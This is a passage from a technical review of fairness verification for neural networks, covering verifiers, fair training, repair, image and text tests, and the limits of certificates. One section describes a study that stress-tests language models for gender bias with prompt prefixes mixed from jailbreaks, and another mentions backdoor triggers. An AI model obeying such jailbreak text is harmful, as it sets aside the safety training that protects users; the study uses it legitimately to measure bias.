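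Akash and colleagues got far lower counts for Fairify, although their machine had 16 processor cores. The most likely reason is a shorter run. This makes the comparison of 18.6 violations with 0.6 a poor guide to what Fairify can do in half an hour, and is another reason not to rank verifiers by counts from different papers.

Chance also affects the results when Fairify examines only a small part of the domain. Fairify found no violation on BM8 in its original half-hour run, but it found one when Kim and colleagues repeated the test. They found violations on 19 of the 25 networks, the same number as Biswas and Rajan, but their 19 included BM8 instead of AC5.

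The violations are much stronger evidence than the counts because anyone can check them, regardless of the machine or time limit used to find them. The conclusion that all 25 networks violate dependency fairness for at least one protected attribute is therefore secure.

The certified shares need more caution because they depend mainly on FairQuant's code. Fairify provides an independent check only where it covered most of the input domain. On GC4 the two tools agree closely, with Fairify certifying 99.0 per cent of the domain and FairQuant 99.7 per cent. On the Adult networks, Fairify certified too little of the domain to confirm or contradict FairQuant's results.

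### Why debiasing can lower a verified score

Tumlin and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing, a training method meant to make networks fairer, on three Adult networks. During training, a second network is trained to predict a person's gender from the first network's output. The first network is penalised when the prediction is correct, so it learns to produce outputs that reveal less about gender.

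The debiasing method improved the usual group statistics. The ratio between women's and men's rates of positive predictions improved by 0.05 to 0.15, and the gap between the shares of high earners that the network correctly identified in each group shrank by 0.05 to 0.14. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. But the Verified Fairness scores, the share of sampled records that pass, were generally lower after debiasing.

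Tumlin and colleagues suggest that debiasing corrects the network for the kinds of people in the training data but not for unusual combinations of attributes nearby, which a verifier also covers. This is possible, but the two measures can disagree even if debiasing affects both kinds of input equally. The debiased networks still receive gender as an input. If men more often have the other attributes that go with a high income, a network can equalise the rates by giving women a higher score than men with identical records. This improves the group statistics but worsens dependency fairness. The race term in the car insurance example had the same effect.

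A third possibility is that debiasing moved more people close to the decision threshold. The published comparison allows the numerical attributes to vary by at least 0.02, so a record near the threshold can fail even if gender has no effect. Having more records there would be enough to lower the scores. Comparing the scores before and after debiasing when only gender changes would help to separate these explanations.

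### Training a network to be fair

Zhang and Sun try to train networks to satisfy dependency fairness, so that nobody has to verify them afterwards. They start from a network that Fairify has proved fair, then randomly replace the protected attribute during training. For two groups coded −1 and +1, the changes to a weight on that attribute cancel on average only if both codes are equally likely. The attribute's value is then random, so the network can't learn anything useful from it.

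Zhang and Sun trained networks on six datasets, including Health (insurance claims) and Law (whether students pass the bar exam). They then changed the protected attribute of each test record and checked whether the label stayed the same. The table shows most of their results.

| Dataset and attribute | Labels unchanged, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|
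| Adult, race | 96.6% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Adult, gender | 96.4% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 84.2% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| German Credit, age | 88.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.1% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Health, gender | 64.1% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law, gender | 25.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

With fair training, every label stayed the same on all six datasets. Accuracy fell by half a point or less except on COMPAS, where it fell by almost five points. Fair training added 2 per cent to the training time on Adult, whereas LCIFR, which trains an encoder to place similar people close together, took about four times as long. LCIFR also left every label unchanged on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, but on Law it left only 51.1 per cent unchanged.

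The guarantee is weaker than an UNSAT answer from a verifier. The argument concerns the average change to each weight, but real training uses a limited number of random draws, so a small dependence on the protected attribute can remain. Even a very small dependence could change the label of someone close to the threshold. Zhang and Sun show that more draws make large deviations unlikely, but this doesn't rule out small ones.

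The argument also has a gap at the start, because the proof assumes that the starting network's numerical output doesn't depend on the protected attribute, but Fairify checks only the label. The starting networks had tiny random weights, and the one for Adult was right for 75.4 per cent of records, about what it would get by predicting a low income for everyone. In such a network, two people can have slightly different scores and still get the same label. Zhang and Sun didn't run a verifier on the trained networks, so the perfect results in their experiment come from testing.

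They contrast their starting networks with AC7, which they describe as having 15 parts with violations after 178 minutes of verification. But in Biswas and Rajan's results, these 15 parts are UNSAT, meaning Fairify proved them fair, and 178 is the average number of seconds per part.

The experiment also lacks an important comparison with a network trained without the protected attribute. If a network satisfies dependency fairness over its whole domain, giving everyone the same value for that attribute would not change any of its decisions, so a network without the attribute could make exactly the same decisions.

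On Adult, the small loss in accuracy suggests that race and gender add little to the prediction once the network has the other attributes. On COMPAS, the loss of almost five points could mean that race carried useful information or that the training method made the network worse. Training a network without the race column would help to show which. That network would also be certain to satisfy dependency fairness, without a special training method or a verifier.

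A verifier is still useful when an auditor receives a finished network that takes the protected attribute as an input, or when the property is broader than dependency fairness. For example, removing gender from the inputs doesn't ensure ε-fairness.

### Repairing a trained network

A developer who finds violations can add them to the training data and train the network again. Akash and colleagues did this with the violations that HyFair found, with mixed results. On AC2, the number of violations found in a search of the same length fell from 2,245 to 1,244, and accuracy fell from 83.2 to 82.3 per cent. But the largest number of score bands for a single profile rose from 19 to 20. On AC8, the share of tested profiles with a violation rose from 57 to 81 per cent after retraining.

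Another approach tested was to leave the network unchanged and refuse to give a prediction for profiles that match certain rules, which HyFair derives from the profiles with the most varied scores. This reduced violations on AC12 from 1,662 to about seven but increased them on AC1. Someone would still have to decide the refused cases.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method that guarantees fairness for a chosen list of people. ProF groups each person on the list with everyone similar, including people whose unprotected attributes differ slightly. It first calculates bounds on the values that reach the network's last layer and adjusts the earlier layers to bring these bounds closer together. It then uses mixed-integer linear programming to change the last layer so that everyone in a group provably gets the same label.

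The bounds must be tight, or the repair will change the network more than necessary. A small network from the paper illustrates this:

$$y = 1 - 0.1\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 6x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 6x_2)\big)$$

If $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 8 and $x_2$ from −1 to 1, each ReLU can reach 14, and simple bounds give a lowest output of −1.8. But the first ReLU reaches 14 only when $x_2 = 1$ and the second only when $x_2 = -1$, and the true lowest output is −0.6. To preserve more of the relation between the two neurons, ProF keeps the bounds as expressions in the inputs when it repairs the last layer.

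On four datasets, ProF removed an average of 95.9 per cent of the unfairness across the full dataset and 93.2 per cent across the whole input domain. If 1,000 records in a dataset had violations before the repair, about 40 would still have them afterwards. The best competing method removed 71.4 and 72.7 per cent. These improvements were measured, not guaranteed; the guarantee covers only the people on the list and those similar to them.

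For dependency fairness alone, replacing the protected attribute with a constant removes every violation and is much simpler than Ma and colleagues' method. ProF is more useful when similar people may also differ slightly in other attributes.

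## Fairness test cases from images, text and language models

For a table of applicants, a fairness query compares two inputs that differ only in the column for sex or race. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has no such column. It consists of 12,288 numbers, and skin tone, lighting and the camera each affect many of them at once. Text raises a similar problem, because a noun, a name or a dialect can reveal a group. Fairness tests for images and text therefore need another way to produce the second input in each pair.

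### Changing skin tone in a photograph

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) produces the second photograph with Glow, a generative model. Glow's encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into another list of 12,288 numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into exactly the same image. Moving through the space of latent codes can change a whole feature of a face, such as its apparent age.

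To find the direction for skin tone, the researchers average the latent codes of all photographs labelled as showing pale skin and subtract the average for the others. If $a$ is the difference, the people who count as similar to the person in $x$ are

$$S(x) = \{E(x) + t \cdot a \,:\, |t| \le \varepsilon\}$$

This is a straight line segment with the original photograph in the middle. A fair network must give the same label to every image along it. In pixel space, the segment becomes a complicated curve that a box around the photograph would approximate poorly.

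Exact solvers can't handle networks of this size, so the method, LASSI, relies on randomized smoothing. Smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common label as the answer. If that label gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and no other label gets more than $p_B$, the answer can't change within a distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

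Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A clearer majority gives a larger radius.

Like LCIFR, the earlier method for tables, LASSI trains a network to place similar people close together in a new space. It then calculates a ball that contains the whole segment in that space. If the ball's radius is smaller than $R$, everyone on the segment gets the same label. LASSI calculates both the ball and $R$ from random samples, so each certificate holds with a probability of at least 98.9 per cent.

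The experiments used CelebA, with 202,599 photographs of celebrities and labels for 40 attributes, and FairFace, with 97,698 photographs balanced by race. Certified rates come from 312 CelebA test photographs and 343 FairFace test photographs.

| Dataset and task | Attribute varied | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, LASSI | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
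| CelebA, smiling | pale skin | 0.6% | 98.0% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| CelebA, smiling | age | 38.2% | 98.8% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| CelebA, smiling | pale skin, age and blond hair | 0.0% | 86.5% | 86.2% | 85.5% |
| FairFace, under or over 30 | race (Black) | 5.7% | 95.0% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| FairFace, nine age groups | race (Black) | 0.0% | 65.9% | 42.2% | 41.5% |

The ordinary network may have treated far more than 0.6 per cent of people fairly. When Peychev and colleagues compared each photograph with the two ends of its segment, the label stayed the same for 78.4 per cent of photographs, and the true share could lie anywhere between the two figures. LASSI raised the result of this simpler test to 99.6 per cent, so it did make the network fairer, but much of the jump in the certified rate may come from making the network easier to certify. The method worked less well on larger images, with the certified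 rate for pale skin falling to 70.6 per cent at 128 × 128 pixels.

The certificates permit some error, so they are not quite proofs. In eight of 150 combinations of model, task, attribute and training run, one certified photograph got a different label at an end of its segment. That is within the permitted error, but a sound verifier would never certify such a photograph.

### When the generator changes more than skin tone

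Because the direction is a difference between averages, it includes any other feature that tends to occur with pale skin in the dataset. If pale celebrities smiled more often in their photographs, moving along the segment would also add a smile. A smile detector that changed its output would be correct, but the test would count it as unfair.

Peychev and colleagues tried other ways to calculate the direction. One method trains a linear classifier to recognise pale skin from the latent codes, then moves at right angles to its decision boundary, which may change fewer other features along with skin tone. With this direction, the certified rate of the ordinary network rose from 0.6 to 34.0 per cent. The segments were of similar length (about 11.5 and 10 units on each side of the photograph), so length alone is unlikely to explain the increase. A third method, which tries to account for the correlation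 between skin tone and smiling, gave 89.0 per cent. A certified rate for "skin tone" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers calculated the direction.

The segment can also leave out people it should include. Glow may be unable to generate some realistic faces, and a real person with darker skin may not lie on the line. CelebA has no photographs of the same person with different skin colours, so it can't be used to measure how often this happens.

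Peychev and colleagues instead ran a check on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-drawn objects, with orientation as the protected attribute and the object's colour as the label. They could compare the segment with true images of the same object in 15 orientations. LASSI certified 81.3 per cent of 300 test images. The label depended on the true orientation for only 0.3 per cent, and LASSI had certified none of those images. This is good evidence that certificates computed with a generator can hold for real variation, but the objects differ in only six known ways, and faces differ in far more. Race is especially difficult because someone has to decide which features of a face should change with it.

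### Pairs of sentences

The simplest way to build a fairness test from text is to replace words from a list, but this produces some bad pairs. Changing "white house" to "black house" has nothing to do with race. Other pairs look similar but should be treated differently. Complaining that a film is "so old" is harmless, but replacing "old" with "gay" makes the complaint an insult, and a comment moderation system should distinguish between them.

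Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, asked people which pairs of comments deserve equal treatment. They built 100,000 training pairs from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments with human judgements of toxicity. Of these pairs, 42,500 came from word lists, another 42,500 from a model that removes the words indicating one group and fills the gaps with words for another, and the remaining 15,000 from comments rewritten by the language model GPT-3.

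In a random test sample of 500 pairs, a majority of five annotators thought that the two comments deserved equal treatment in 78.8 per cent of pairs. The figure was between 93.7 and 97.5 per cent, depending on how the pairs were made, in an earlier survey that covered only changes between male and female, Christian and Muslim, and black and white. The full collection also contains stranger changes, such as replacing "boys" with "Hindus" in a comment about fishing trips, which can make the comment sound mocking.

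An ordinary toxicity classifier gave both sentences the same label in 82.1 per cent of the test pairs that people thought should be labelled alike. Training with a penalty for scoring the two sentences differently raised this to 96.5 per cent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, fell from 88.2 to 85.9 per cent.

The improvement depends on how the pairs were generated. A classifier trained on pairs from a list of 50 terms gave both members of a pair the same label for 98.3 per cent of new pairs from that list, but for only 86.3 per cent of pairs from the gap-filling model. A benchmark that uses the same word list as the training data will therefore make a classifier look fairer than it is.

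The human judgements are also uncertain. Dorner and colleagues collected two more opinions on 500 pairs where one worker had asked for equal treatment but a trained model's prediction was uncertain, and the majority went against equal treatment for 47 per cent of them. They advise against using their labels directly in high-stakes applications, partly because the annotators were mostly American and were not experts in discrimination law. A list of pairs also tests only the pairs it contains, whereas a verifier can cover a whole box around the variants of a sentence, as in safeNLP.

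### Certificates from random prompts

Language models answer in free text, so a person or a program has to judge whether two answers differ unfairly. The leading models are also too large for current verifiers, and companies often keep their weights secret. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only a model's answers to estimate how often they are unbiased.

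The method starts with prompts that differ only in the group named, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. Both prompts get the same random prefix, and a program called a bias detector compares the answers. After 50 rounds with fresh prefixes, a standard statistical method (Clopper–Pearson) turns the number of unbiased results into an interval that contains the true probability of an unbiased result with at least 95 per cent confidence.

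Even a perfect record leaves room for bias. If all 50 results are unbiased, the lower end of the interval is

$$0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.929$$

A model that gave biased answers for 7 per cent of prefixes would have about a 2.7 per cent chance of passing all 50 rounds. One biased result in 50 gives a confidence interval of about 89.4 to 99.9 per cent for the rate of unbiased answers, whereas a verifier that found one counterexample would return SAT, meaning that the property is false. UNSAT rules out every counterexample in the region, but a confidence interval only bounds how common counterexamples are among prompts drawn in the stated way, and it may be wrong.

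Running more rounds can raise the lower limit. A limit of 99 per cent requires 368 unbiased results in a row, and 99.9 per cent requires 3,688. These stricter tests are practical because a certificate with 50 rounds takes one or two minutes, but no finite number of rounds would give a limit of 100 per cent.

The table shows results for gender, averaged over 250 sentences about professions from the BOLD dataset. The last column shows results for prefixes made by mixing instructions from several jailbreaks and changing some of the words at random. Jailbreaks are texts written to make a model ignore its safety training.

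| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Interval, random prefixes | Interval, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

The models' results are almost identical on the fixed prompts but differ greatly under attack. However, the last column mainly measures resistance to people who want biased answers, so it is a poor guide to how a model treats ordinary users.

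The bias detector is a more serious weakness, because it matched human judgement in only 76 per cent of cases. The intervals account for the random choice of prefixes but not for the detector's errors, so the true rate of bias could lie well outside them. Refusals also count as unbiased, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, much as a network with zero weights satisfies dependency fairness. Chaudhary and colleagues report that refusals explain some of the good results for GPT-4, Claude and Llama.

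### Tests for newer language models

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a certificate for one model doesn't cover its successor. It is unclear whether anyone has published such certificates for the leading models of 2026. *Lumos* (2025) rewrites the bias test as a short program that generates random prompts, which should make the test easier to repeat. Most newer work tests models on lists of questions and tries to improve the questions or the judging of answers.

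*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) introduces CAB, a set of realistic open-ended questions checked by people. Its judge distinguishes a biased answer from one that refuses or merely mentions that bias exists, which avoids one of the problems above. But an automatic search selected questions that provoked bias, so a model's CAB score can't be used to estimate how often users encounter bias.

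*Compared to What?* (2026) raises an objection that applies to most tests with paired prompts. Language models also change their answers after a harmless rewording of the prompt. Suppose answers change in 12 per cent of cases when "man" becomes "woman", and in 10 per cent after a neutral rewording. Most of the 12 per cent is then probably due to ordinary instability. Testers need the neutral rewording as a baseline before they can attribute the change to gender.

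Some paired questions should get different answers, particularly in medicine. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders judged that the answers should be the same for 91 per cent of question pairs. They found bias at a rate of 26 per cent (confidence interval 20 to 31 per cent), but the rate differed significantly between graders.

### Unequal robustness between groups

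An ordinary robustness test can also reveal unfairness, without changing anyone's apparent race or sex. It applies the same perturbation budget to every photograph and compares how well the network withstands it in each group. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call a difference of this kind robustness bias. For a group $P$ and a budget $\tau$, they calculate

$$I_P(\tau) = \frac{\text{number in } P \text{ with the correct label and } d(x) > \tau}{\text{number in } P}$$

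where $d(x)$ is the distance from photograph $x$ to the nearest point at which the label changes. In their toy example, a classifier labels everyone correctly, but an attacker with a given budget can change the label for 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. A comparison of accuracy would miss this completely.

They then tested networks that predict age from the faces in UTKFace, a dataset with labels for age, gender and race. Attacks gave upper limits on the distances, and randomized smoothing gave lower limits. Every network tended to be less robust on faces labelled Black than on the rest, and more robust on faces labelled Asian, though the size of the difference varied. Nanda and colleagues regard predicting age from a face as a flawed task and used it only to demonstrate the problem.

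A gap in certified robustness between groups may not reflect a real difference, because the bounds may be looser for one group. Nanda and colleagues compared estimates from smoothing and from attacks with exact distances to the decision boundary in a simple model, for 151 groups defined by class or by a protected attribute. Smoothing gave the correct direction of the difference for 101 groups and attacks for 125. It is safer to compare a certified lower bound for one group with an attack-based upper bound for the other. If a verifier certifies 80 per cent of one group and an attack on the same network succeeds for 30 per cent of another, at most 70 per cent of the second group can be robust, so the gap is at least ten percentage points.

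Average certified accuracy hides gaps between groups, especially when one group is small, as in a test set with 900 photographs of group A and 100 of group B.

| Network | Certified, group A | Certified, group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 85% | 85% | 85.0% |
| Y | 90% | 40% | 85.0% |
| Z | 94% | 30% | 87.6% |

The average can't distinguish X from Y, and a developer who relied on it would choose Z, which protects group B worst.

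Smoothing can create such a gap even if the network labels both groups correctly. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a photograph whose correct label wins by 90 per cent to 10 has a certified radius of 0.64, compared with 0.13 if the vote is 60 to 40. At a budget of 0.5, a group with mostly clear majorities would therefore have a larger share of its photographs certified than a group with mostly narrow ones. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) also cites a 2021 finding that smoothing shrinks the decision boundaries and makes accuracy less equal between classes.

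Newer certified measurements mostly compare types of object. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) splits the average certified score of each of 22 image classifiers into a score for each class. Cats were the least robust class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and the more robust models tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. The larger gaps may partly result from higher scores overall, since doubling every class's score would also double the gap. Shah and colleagues also calculate a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that such a doubling would not change.

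*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve the worst class directly. It derives an upper limit on that class's error from the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, which records how often a network mistakes each class for another. Training the network to keep this eigenvalue small improved certified robustness for the worst class on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

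Recent figures for groups of people are harder to find. *FIDA* (2026) reports unequal accuracy and attack success across five race groups in UTKFace, but it studies backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a network, so its results don't measure robustness to small perturbations. It also suggests that accuracy was lower for the group labelled "Other" because that label covers so many different identities. Comparing certified robustness across groups would take little extra computation, since a verifier already produces a result for each photograph. The benchmark's makers would only have to report those results by group.

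## What a fairness certificate says about decisions on real people

Suppose a verifier returns UNSAT for a lender's network, with race as the protected attribute and every possible applicant in the input domain. Kim and colleagues write in *FairQuant* that a model with such a proof "may be used as is". The proof only partly supports that conclusion, because it establishes a fact about a formula, while the conclusion is a judgement about loans.

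### What the proof establishes

A proof of dependency fairness applies to one set of weights, one way of encoding the attributes and one region of inputs. Within that region, changing only the protected attribute never changes the label. If a lender retrains the network, recodes a column or accepts applicants outside the stated ranges, someone has to run the verifier again.

Within those limits, and rounding errors aside, a certificate holds without exception. If the property is false, a verifier can return two applicants who differ in only one input but receive different labels. Such a pair is unusually clear evidence for a regulator or a court because that input must have changed the label, whereas a gap between the approval rates of two groups may have many causes.

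The proof is therefore good evidence about direct use of the protected attribute, though it concerns the label and not the score behind it.

### Proxies for the protected attribute

A network that never receives the applicant's race passes the check automatically, and a certified network that does receive it could make the same decisions without it. Kusner and colleagues call omitting the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness" and note that the remaining attributes can contain similar information.

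For example, a lender might have 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants and use a network that approves everyone with a postcode in the north of the city and refuses everyone in the south. In both racial groups, 70 per cent of applicants would repay a loan, whether they live in the north or the south.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the north | 800 | 300 |
| Live in the south | 200 | 700 |
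| Approval rate | 80% | 30% |
| Would repay | 700 | 700 |
| Would repay but get no loan | 140 | 490 |

Two applicants who differ only in race have the same postcode, so they get the same label, the verifier returns UNSAT, and the certified share is 100 per cent. But the lender refuses reliable Black applicants three and a half times as often as reliable white ones, for no financial reason.

Unequal rates are not always unfair. If the main employer in the south had just closed and borrowers there were defaulting more often, the lender would have a reason unrelated to race for considering postcodes. The proof would be the same with or without such a reason, because the formula includes neither repayments nor the population, so someone has to establish the reason from other evidence.

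The lender could also have Urban and colleagues' verifier treat ZIP code as the sensitive attribute, which would quickly produce a northern and a southern applicant with different labels. This check covers only the proxies that someone has thought of. A network can also infer race from several attributes that each reveal little, and a lender that protected every attribute correlated with race might have none left to base a decision on.

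### Changing a column and changing a person's group

Verification papers that call flipping a single attribute "counterfactual fairness" encourage readers to take a certificate as proof that a rejected applicant would also have been rejected had she been white. Tumlin and colleagues, for example, cite Kusner and colleagues for such a flip, but under the original definition, anything that depends on the person's group changes too.

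For example, a hypothetical law school uses a network that admits applicants with a test score above 152. The average score is 150 in one group and 155 in the other, and a researcher assumes that unequal schooling causes the gap. To apply Kusner and colleagues' test to an applicant from the first group who scored 150, the researcher first uses her record to infer her background, which in this case is exactly average for her group. The researcher then changes her group and recalculates her score, which becomes 155. The school would have admitted her with that score, so the decision fails the test. The flip test finds no violation because it changes only the group column and leaves her score at 150.

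A verifier could also check the causal version. The line in the query that sets the two test scores equal would instead set one five points higher than the other, though justifying that difference is the hard part. The verifier would then return SAT, and any score above 147 and up to 152 would be a counterexample.

Kusner and colleagues tried the causal test on models that predict first-year grades, using records of 21,790 students from 163 US law schools. One model used only earlier grades and entrance test scores, so it would pass the flip test automatically. They assumed a causal model in which race and sex affect both inputs, and simulated each student's record with a different race or sex. The model failed the causal test because its predictions shifted when race changed. Changing sex hardly shifted the predictions, since the estimated effects of sex on grades and test scores were small.

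Two other models satisfied the causal test by design. One predicted grades from an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and the other from the part of the grades and scores that race and sex did not explain. Their typical errors were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.894 for the model that only left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. The loss of accuracy was modest, but accuracy was measured against law school grades, which Kusner and colleagues also believe to be biased, so it is a doubtful measure of what a fair model loses.

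The causal test's weakness is that it depends on a model that data can't fully confirm. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, notes that two causal models can predict the same results for every observation and experiment but differ on which predictors are fair. In the law school example, one model might assume that an applicant would be just as far above or below average if she belonged to the other group. An applicant with a score of 146, four points below her group's average, would then have had 151 in the other group, and the school would have rejected her either way. Another model might assume that she would have been four points above the other group's average, which would give her a score of 159 and a place. If scores are spread symmetrically around each average, both models predict the same distribution of scores for each group, so data on scores alone can't exclude the second model,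 even though it is far-fetched.

Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable. They advise researchers to treat causal models as provisional, and mention a method that enforces approximate fairness under several competing models at once. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that anyone who applies their test must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. The flip test requires none of these assumptions or choices, so two auditors with opposite views of society will get the same answer from it, but they won't learn anything about unequal schooling.

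### Whether race or sex can change alone

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to modularity, the assumption in causal diagrams that sex or race is a separate trait whose effects a researcher can switch off one at a time. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society. They compare sex with religion. A diagram might allow a researcher to replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple and leave "Catholic" unchanged, but if Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, the changed category is no longer Catholicism.

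Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. This gap arose because women more often applied to the more competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. An admissions network that considered the department and the applicant's qualifications, but not sex, would satisfy dependency fairness. They argue, however, that the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex. A comparison that holds the department constant therefore leaves out some of what people dispute when they ask whether the admissions were fair.

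They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but they argue that it would lack the special wrongness of sex discrimination, because earlobes don't affect how society treats people in other ways. The formula for dependency fairness is the same for earlobes as for sex, so a verifier can find violations for both, but the reason for taking one more seriously has to come from outside the mathematics.

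One reply is that verification doesn't require a theory of what sex is. The verifier proves a fact about a column of numbers, so nobody has to imagine a woman becoming a man while the rest of her life stays the same. The criticism applies when someone reads the result as a statement about the person.

Kusner and colleagues also defend the causal claim. They regard a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which are possible in practice. For example, researchers who randomise the names on job applications change an employer's perception of race. Flipping a column has a similar effect on software. This reply is unlikely to persuade Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who think that most interpretations of such experiments repeat the mistake. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) tries to avoid the dispute by using backtracking counterfactuals,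 which keep the causal relations intact and describe how earlier circumstances would have had to be different. This method doesn't assume that race or sex can change alone.

### Biased training labels

Dependency fairness doesn't refer to the training labels, so a certificate can't show whether they were fair. Arrest records depend partly on where police patrol, and in an example from Kusner and colleagues, segregated housing links patrol locations to race. A network trained on these records could predict arrests from the neighbourhood, ignore race and still get a complete certificate.

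If managers used to rate women lower than equally good men, a certified network can't reproduce this bias through the column for sex. It could still mark down people who have taken career breaks, if that helps to predict the managers' ratings.

*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) tests how far one person's prediction depends on a few training labels. The method changes up to about 0.1 per cent of the labels, retrains the network and checks whether that person's prediction changes. There are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose even ten labels from 10,000 records, so the method has to estimate which labels matter most.

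It does this in two ways. The first replaces the network with linear regression, for which the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels $y_i$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, y_i, \qquad z = x^T (X^T X)^{-1} X^T$$

Here $x$ is the person's record and $X$ is the table of training records. A label with a large $z_i$, positive or negative, has a large influence on the prediction. The second estimate compares which hidden neurons are active for the person and for each training record. Training records with patterns similar to the person's pass through similar linear functions, so their labels are more likely to matter. The method averages the two scores and starts with the labels that rank highest.

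The table shows results for five of the seven datasets. The last column is for labels chosen at random, with the same number of attempts.

| Dataset | Labels the method could change | People tested | Predictions changed | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1 of 600 | 182 | 38 | 17 |
| COMPAS | 4 of 3,702 | 200 | 27 | 10 |
| Credit Card Default | 18 of 18,000 | 200 | 18 | 5 |
| Bank Marketing | 19 of 18,292 | 200 | 24 | 9 |
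| Adult | 28 of 27,132 | 200 | 44 | 15 |

On German Credit, the outcome depended on a single label for about a fifth of the people tested. An exhaustive search over the eligible labels confirmed that the method had found every such case. The larger datasets were too big to search exhaustively, so the true numbers there may be higher.

The method can complement a certificate, because users can limit it to people whose predicted label stays the same when the protected attribute changes. They can also limit the label changes to training records from the same group with the same outcome. For example, the method then tests whether a woman whom the network classed as a low earner would have got a different result if a few similar women in the training data had been labelled differently.

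However, a changed prediction doesn't show that any label was biased, because the method picks labels for their influence, whether or not anyone suspects they are wrong. A neural network can also give different predictions after retraining on the same data if its random starting weights differ. Kim, Mitchell and Wang fixed the random seeds so that only the labels varied. This isolates the effect of the labels but doesn't show whether that effect is larger than the ordinary variation between training runs. Retraining on the original labels with several seeds would provide a baseline for that variation.

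The choice of 0.1 per cent is also arbitrary, and the researchers leave it to experts in each field to set realistic limits. If the search finds nothing, an influential set of labels may still exist. Methods for simpler models, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, can prove that no small set of label changes would alter a prediction, but they do not apply directly to neural networks.

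### Cut-offs and the people who use the output

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a "framing trap", in which researchers check part of a system and draw conclusions about the whole. The network's output is only one part of a decision on a loan or bail.

A fairness certificate can stop holding when the cut-off changes. In the hiring network, a verifier can prove that both applicants in each of the 18 pairs with interview scores of 3 to 5 get the same label when the cut-off is zero. Suppose the employer has too many candidates and raises the cut-off to 1.5. A woman with a score of 4 and two years of experience has an output of 2.08 and stays on the list, while the matching man has an output of 1.48 and drops off it. The applicants in four of the 18 pairs now get different labels, although the network's weights and the applicants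 are the same. A proof that covers the range of cut-offs an employer might use would rule this out, as would a proof that the output itself doesn't depend on gender.

Selbst and colleagues discuss risk scores in criminal courts, where judges see the score as a recommendation and may follow it, ignore it or depart from it in biased ways. Suppose software recommends release for 60 per cent of Black defendants and 60 per cent of white defendants. If a judge overrides 30 per cent of those recommendations for Black defendants and 10 per cent for white defendants, the court releases 42 per cent of Black defendants and 54 per cent of white defendants. A proof that matching defendants get the same recommendation would still be correct, but it wouldn't cover the judge's decisions.

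*Science and Technology Studies*, an online text on the same traps, warns that a system of parts that each seem fair may be unfair as a whole. This is a serious problem for group fairness. Two screening stages might each pass half of the men and half of the women, but if the same men pass both stages and no woman passes both, half of the men get through and none of the women. Dependency fairness is more reliable here. If every stage gives matching applicants the same label, and later stages use only the same records and the earlier labels, matching applicants get the same final result. The guarantee no longer holds if someone who can see the applicant's name or face makes one of the decisions.

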